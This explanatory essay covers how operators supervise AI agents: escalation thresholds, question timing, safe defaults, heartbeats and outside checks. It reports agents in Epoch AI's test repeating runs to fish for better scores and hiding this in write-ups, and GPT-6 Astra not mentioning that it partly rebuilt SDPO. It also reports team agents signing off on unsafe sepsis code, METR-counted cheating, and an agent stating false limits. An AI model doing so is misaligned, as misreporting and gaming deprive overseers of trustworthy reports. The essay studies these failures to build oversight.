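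The models made better choices when the researchers told them that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold for acting without escalating at 75% confidence. With that information and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. These figures may not apply to current agents, because most of the models were small, all are now old, and the decisions were simple choices between two options.

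A safer approach is to set the threshold from measured errors. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers. Its developers ran it on test cases with known answers and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. The shop's owner needs an error rate below 5%, because above that it is better for the agent to ask. If she checks 60 of the agent's confident decisions and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% sure that it meets her standard.

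### Early questions and late ones

An answer can also come too late to be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and then supplied it at different points in the agent's work. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models. On one set of tasks, where agents use various online tools, the share solved in at least one of three attempts was:

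| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with a missing goal doesn't know what to produce, and one with a missing input doesn't know which data to use. Learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone after 30% of the steps. Gulati and colleagues write that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway, but in these results most of that value was also gone by the 30% mark.

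They also conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but this was clearly true only for information about inputs. Late information about the goal made almost no difference. When code repair tasks were missing rules, agents solved 68% of them if they received the rules after 90% of the steps and 56% if they never received them. The groups were small, with 5 to 28 pairs of task and model for each kind of information.

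This makes questions urgent in a way that pages are not. If an hour-long task lacks a clear goal and the agent keeps working, the answer needs to arrive within about six minutes to be nearly as good as full instructions. An operator who answers questions every two hours would be too late, so the agent should stop the work that depends on the goal, even if it can continue with the rest.

Agents that chose for themselves when to ask questions didn't choose well. In 300 further sessions with incomplete tasks and a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The study describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, although every task had something missing and only some of the gaps were harmless. Newer models have since replaced all three.

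In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents built software from a client's incomplete requirements. They either asked all their questions before writing any code or could alternate between asking and coding. Two models each did 100 tasks both ways. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked first and on 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. Being able to ask while coding made the results worse, perhaps because the agents struggled to fit late answers into existing code. This supports having an agent interview its operator before starting.

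Some questions still come up during the work. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents raised 125 escalations, and another agent, acting for the user, settled 96 of them. The other 29 reached the user and took about five minutes each, under two and a half hours in total. In 17 of these, the user only had to clarify the task or how to do it, for example by saying that success meant passing every test. Better instructions at the start could have prevented many of those. A wrong answer among the 96 would have been harder to catch, because the user never saw the question.

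### When a default answer is unsafe

A default takes effect when nobody is paying attention, so it should be the option that does the least harm if it is wrong, even if another answer is more likely. Suppose an agent asks whether Saturday's 20% discount covers gift cards, and there is an 80% chance that the owner would say yes. The default should still be no if wrongly giving the discount would do more harm than wrongly refusing it.

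- If the default is "no" and she wanted "yes", she can extend the discount when she wakes up, after losing perhaps $30 in sales. The expected cost is 80% × $30 = $24.
- If the default is "yes" and she wanted "no", customers may already have bought $5,000 worth of gift cards for $4,000, and she can't easily take them back. The expected cost is 20% × $1,000 = $200.

If no one answers the agent, the default should be "no", even though "no" is probably the wrong answer. CHAP's HR example follows the same logic, because "case by case" promises the employee nothing.

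Some questions have no harmless option. When the shop's catalogue is running late, missing the printer's deadline and dropping the wholesale pages both do lasting harm, so no default is safe unless the owner has chosen it in advance.

Waiting can also be unsafe if, as Pan warned, the agent has left something half finished. An agent partway through a price update should finish or undo it before waiting.

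In CHAP's example, the bot writes the question, the options, the default and the deadline. An overconfident agent could make its preferred option the default and set a five-minute deadline at 3:00 a.m. If the owner slept through the deadline, her silence would count as approval. The owner should set the defaults and minimum waiting times for each kind of question, and software outside the agent should enforce them, as in Tallam's design.

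The facts may also change before the deadline. An agent might ask whether to refund a customer or send a replacement, with a refund as the default, and a colleague might send the replacement while the agent waits. The agent should therefore check the order again before it applies the default. An answer that arrives just after the deadline is still useful if the agent can reverse what it did. CHAP has a command for replacing earlier work, and the log keeps both versions.

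The owner can also use the log to check how often defaults apply. If an agent falls back on the default for 40 of its 50 questions in a week, she is barely supervising it. She should either have the questions sent somewhere she will see them or, where the default has worked well, make that default a standing instruction so that the agent stops asking.

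## Agents that overstate results or stay silent about problems

A question with a deadline and a safe default helps only if the agent asks it. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished won't ask, so its operator gets a completion report instead of a warning. On-call teams would call this a missed alert. They reduce the risk of missed alerts by measuring a service from outside, whereas an agent's message is the agent's own account of its work.

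### Epoch AI's test: write-ups that were better than the results

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether agents can invent a method for training AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They had to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training and beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

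On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% once Epoch accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains outside the rules of the task. Fable 5's method didn't improve anything.

Both write-ups described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

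Repeating a run can show that a good result was luck. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 53. Someone who sees only that score can't tell that it was luck, but a new run has only about a 7% chance of scoring that high, so one more run would usually reveal it.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention.

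Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result. The test covered one research problem and a handful of models, so it doesn't show how often agents overstate ordinary work. Unlike most operators, Epoch knew what people had achieved on the same problem, and its researchers had time to read the transcripts.

### Teams of agents: nobody checks the whole

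Adding more agents may not help, even though one could catch another's mistakes. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on safety and ethics. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In the main test, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. No program could meet both goals. Reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the $1,000 limit allowed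 treatment for only 14 people. The agents had to choose how much of each goal to give up.

A single agent did the task, and so did a team of nine, in which a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated each setup about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

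Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts to see what the agents did. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to see it miss sick patients. In the basic team, an agent saw this in only about 27% of runs, averaged over the five models. When agents in teams did see it, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some left the problem to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing. Others said nothing and signed off on their own part.

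In a statistical analysis, differences in testing and in noticing and fixing problems account for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so the analysis doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

They also tried several changes to the team, on this task and on a second one in which agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The table shows the average gain in safety over the basic team, in percentage points. Safety is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second.

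| Setup | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Neither did telling them to escalate concerns to the manager, or having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for harm to the whole system. The group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6.

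On-call teams settled on a similar arrangement, in which each page has one owner. For any new alert, Google also asks whether other people are getting paged for the same issue, which would make at least one of the pages unnecessary. However, monitoring software has already found the fault when someone is paged, whereas a safety lead has to find it first. Escalation to the manager may have failed because the coders never looked for problems to escalate.

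The evidence for a safety lead is weaker on the news task. The lead alone made almost no difference there, and testing, noticing and fixing explained little of the gap. Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points behind the single agent on that task, so good behavior on one task is a poor guide to behavior on another. An operator of an agent team should probably name a lead and write down what the whole result must achieve, since the two together were the most reliable change on both tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

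### Looking from inside and from outside

A safety lead is still an agent that reports on agents. For evidence that doesn't depend on their word, operators can borrow from Google, which divides monitoring into two kinds:

- **White-box monitoring** uses information from inside the system, such as logs and internal counters. It can detect trouble before users notice, including failures that automatic retries hide.
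- **Black-box monitoring** tests what a user would see, for example by loading a web page and checking its contents. It detects problems that are already happening and is of little use for predicting new ones.

Google relies mainly on white-box monitoring and adds a few critical black-box tests. It needs them for failures such as a server returning a success code with the wrong content. The load balancer counts that response as good, and only a test of the whole system can find the mistake.

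An agent's completion report can be wrong in the same way. Suppose one of the online shop's agents reports that it has repaired the checkout page. The software around the agent logs the files it changed and the commands that failed, which is white-box evidence. This log is more reliable than the report because the model doesn't write it. Sol's write-up omitted its repeated runs, but Epoch's researchers could find them in the record of its work. Even a perfect log can't show that customers can pay, though. For that, the owner needs a program that places a test order through the website every ten minutes and pages her if the order fails. The test works whichever agent broke the page, and whether or not that agent noticed.

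### The dead man's switch

Monitoring software can crash too, and then it sends no alerts, just as when nothing is wrong. The Prometheus documentation therefore recommends monitoring the monitoring system, preferably with one test that checks whether an alert reaches somebody's email rather than a separate alert for each component along the way.

A dead man's switch is a way to do this. The name comes from a control that stops a train if the driver lets go. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes an alert that fires all the time. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* prints the rule, which contains only a constant, so its condition always holds. Its severity is "none", because nobody should respond to it. Alertmanager sends the alert to an outside service, which notifies a person if the alert stops arriving. The team doesn't have to predict whether the fault will be a crashed server,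 a bad password or a firewall that blocks the messages.

With Alertmanager's default four-hour repeat interval, the outside service would have to wait at least four hours before raising the alarm. A team that wants to know within 15 minutes has to shorten the interval for this one alert.

A heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is still running, makes the same switch possible for agents. Erik could have Bob's server contact an outside service every five minutes, which would text him after three missed signals. The service should run on different machines from Bob and use an account that Bob can't change. Otherwise one power failure, or one bad edit by Bob, could stop both the heartbeat and the alarm. Erik should also switch off the heartbeat occasionally to check that the text arrives.

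### A stalled agent that sends nothing

A heartbeat can continue after the work has stopped, so the operator has to choose carefully which signal to monitor. Suppose the shop's owner has an agent update the prices of 600 products overnight. The agent updates 120 products an hour and has to finish before she opens a sale at 7:00 a.m. A separate program checks the shop's database every few minutes and counts the products with a new price.

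- **11:00 p.m.** The agent starts, and should finish at 4:00.
- **1:30 a.m.** It has updated 300 products. It requests a page from a supplier's website, and no reply comes. Nobody set a time limit for such requests, so the agent's software waits indefinitely. The model isn't running during the wait and can't report anything.
- **2:00 a.m.** The count has been 300 for half an hour. The separate program restarts the agent, which skips the finished products and continues from its saved record.
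- **4:30 a.m.** If the restart worked, the agent finishes. The owner reads about the delay in her morning digest.

If the restart didn't work, the program can keep trying for a while before it wakes her. The remaining work takes two and a half hours, and reaching her and getting a decision takes another 45 minutes, so the program should page her by 3:45 at the latest. Without the program, she would get up at 7:00 to a sale with half the old prices and no message from the agent.

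Other signals would have been less useful:

| Signal | If a request hangs | If the agent keeps redoing one product |
|---|---|---|
| A timer on the agent's server sends "running" every five minutes | Continues | Continues |
| The agent writes a progress report every few steps | Stops | Continues |
| A separate program counts finished products | Stays at 300 | Stays at 300 |

The timer is still useful because it reveals a crashed server within minutes. Of the three, only the count detects both stalls.

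An agent that is waiting for an answer also makes no progress. Its software should record that it is waiting, so that the owner gets a reminder about the question and the program doesn't restart the agent. CHAP's message for abstaining serves a similar purpose. Some tasks, such as research, have nothing to count, so the operator can instead set a deadline for a first draft, much as Prometheus pages someone when a batch job hasn't succeeded recently enough.

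### Checking the finished work

The count would reach 600 even if every price were wrong. The owner could have a script pick 20 products at random and compare their prices with the suppliers' lists. If 10% of the prices are wrong, the script has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 1% are wrong, it has only an 18% chance. Comparing all 600 would be better if a script can do it easily. The agent shouldn't choose the sample or be able to edit the script.

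Judgment is harder to script. InfoQ (2026) reports that agents often overrate their own results, particularly in design work, and that Anthropic responded by adding a separate agent as evaluator. The evaluator uses the application in a browser and grades its design, originality, craft and functionality. The agent that builds the application then receives the criticism. Anthropic first had to turn subjective judgments of quality into criteria an agent could grade.

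This success seems to conflict with the failed reviews in the sepsis test. One possible reason is that Anthropic's evaluator uses the complete application, whereas those reviewers approved one part at a time. The two also had different aims, and a better-looking application isn't evidence that an evaluator will catch a dangerous one. An evaluator that runs on the same model as the builder may also make the same mistakes, which isn't a risk with a script that places an order.

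Tasks with known answers test the agent itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. If an agent checks her suppliers' invoices, the shop's owner can run a much simpler test by slipping in a few invoices with made-up errors.

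She needs to plant more than a few errors, though. An agent that misses one error in five still has a 33% chance of finding all of the first five. If she plants 20 over several weeks, the chance of finding them all falls to about 1%. She should score the planted errors separately from the real invoices, as with artificial traffic for quiet services.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The owner should therefore keep her list of planted errors where the agent can't read it, and occasionally check how the agent found the errors.

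### A wrong price that passes every test

Suppose a supplier used to list a set of six cups for $30 and now lists a single cup for $5. The agent copies the $5, and the shop starts selling sets of six for the price of one cup. The agent finishes all 600 products, the price matches the supplier's list, and the test order goes through. The agent did copy every price correctly, so its report is accurate as far as it goes.

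Outside tests also can't confirm that an agent was right to give up. A test order can show that the checkout page works, but no test can show that a faster page is impossible. The agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* wrongly reported limits that were overcome when people asked further questions. People had already gone further than Epoch's agents, which is the only reason Epoch knew the agents had stopped short. A black-box test also can't replace an agent's warning that a credential will expire next week, because nothing has failed yet. The owner should keep reading such warnings, even if she no longer accepts a completion report without a test.

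She might look through a few changed products each morning as a customer would, but with 600 products she could easily miss the cups. After the first mistake of this kind, she can add a rule that holds back any price that falls by more than half. That rule would have caught the cups, but it won't catch the smaller drop when a supplier starts quoting prices without sales tax.
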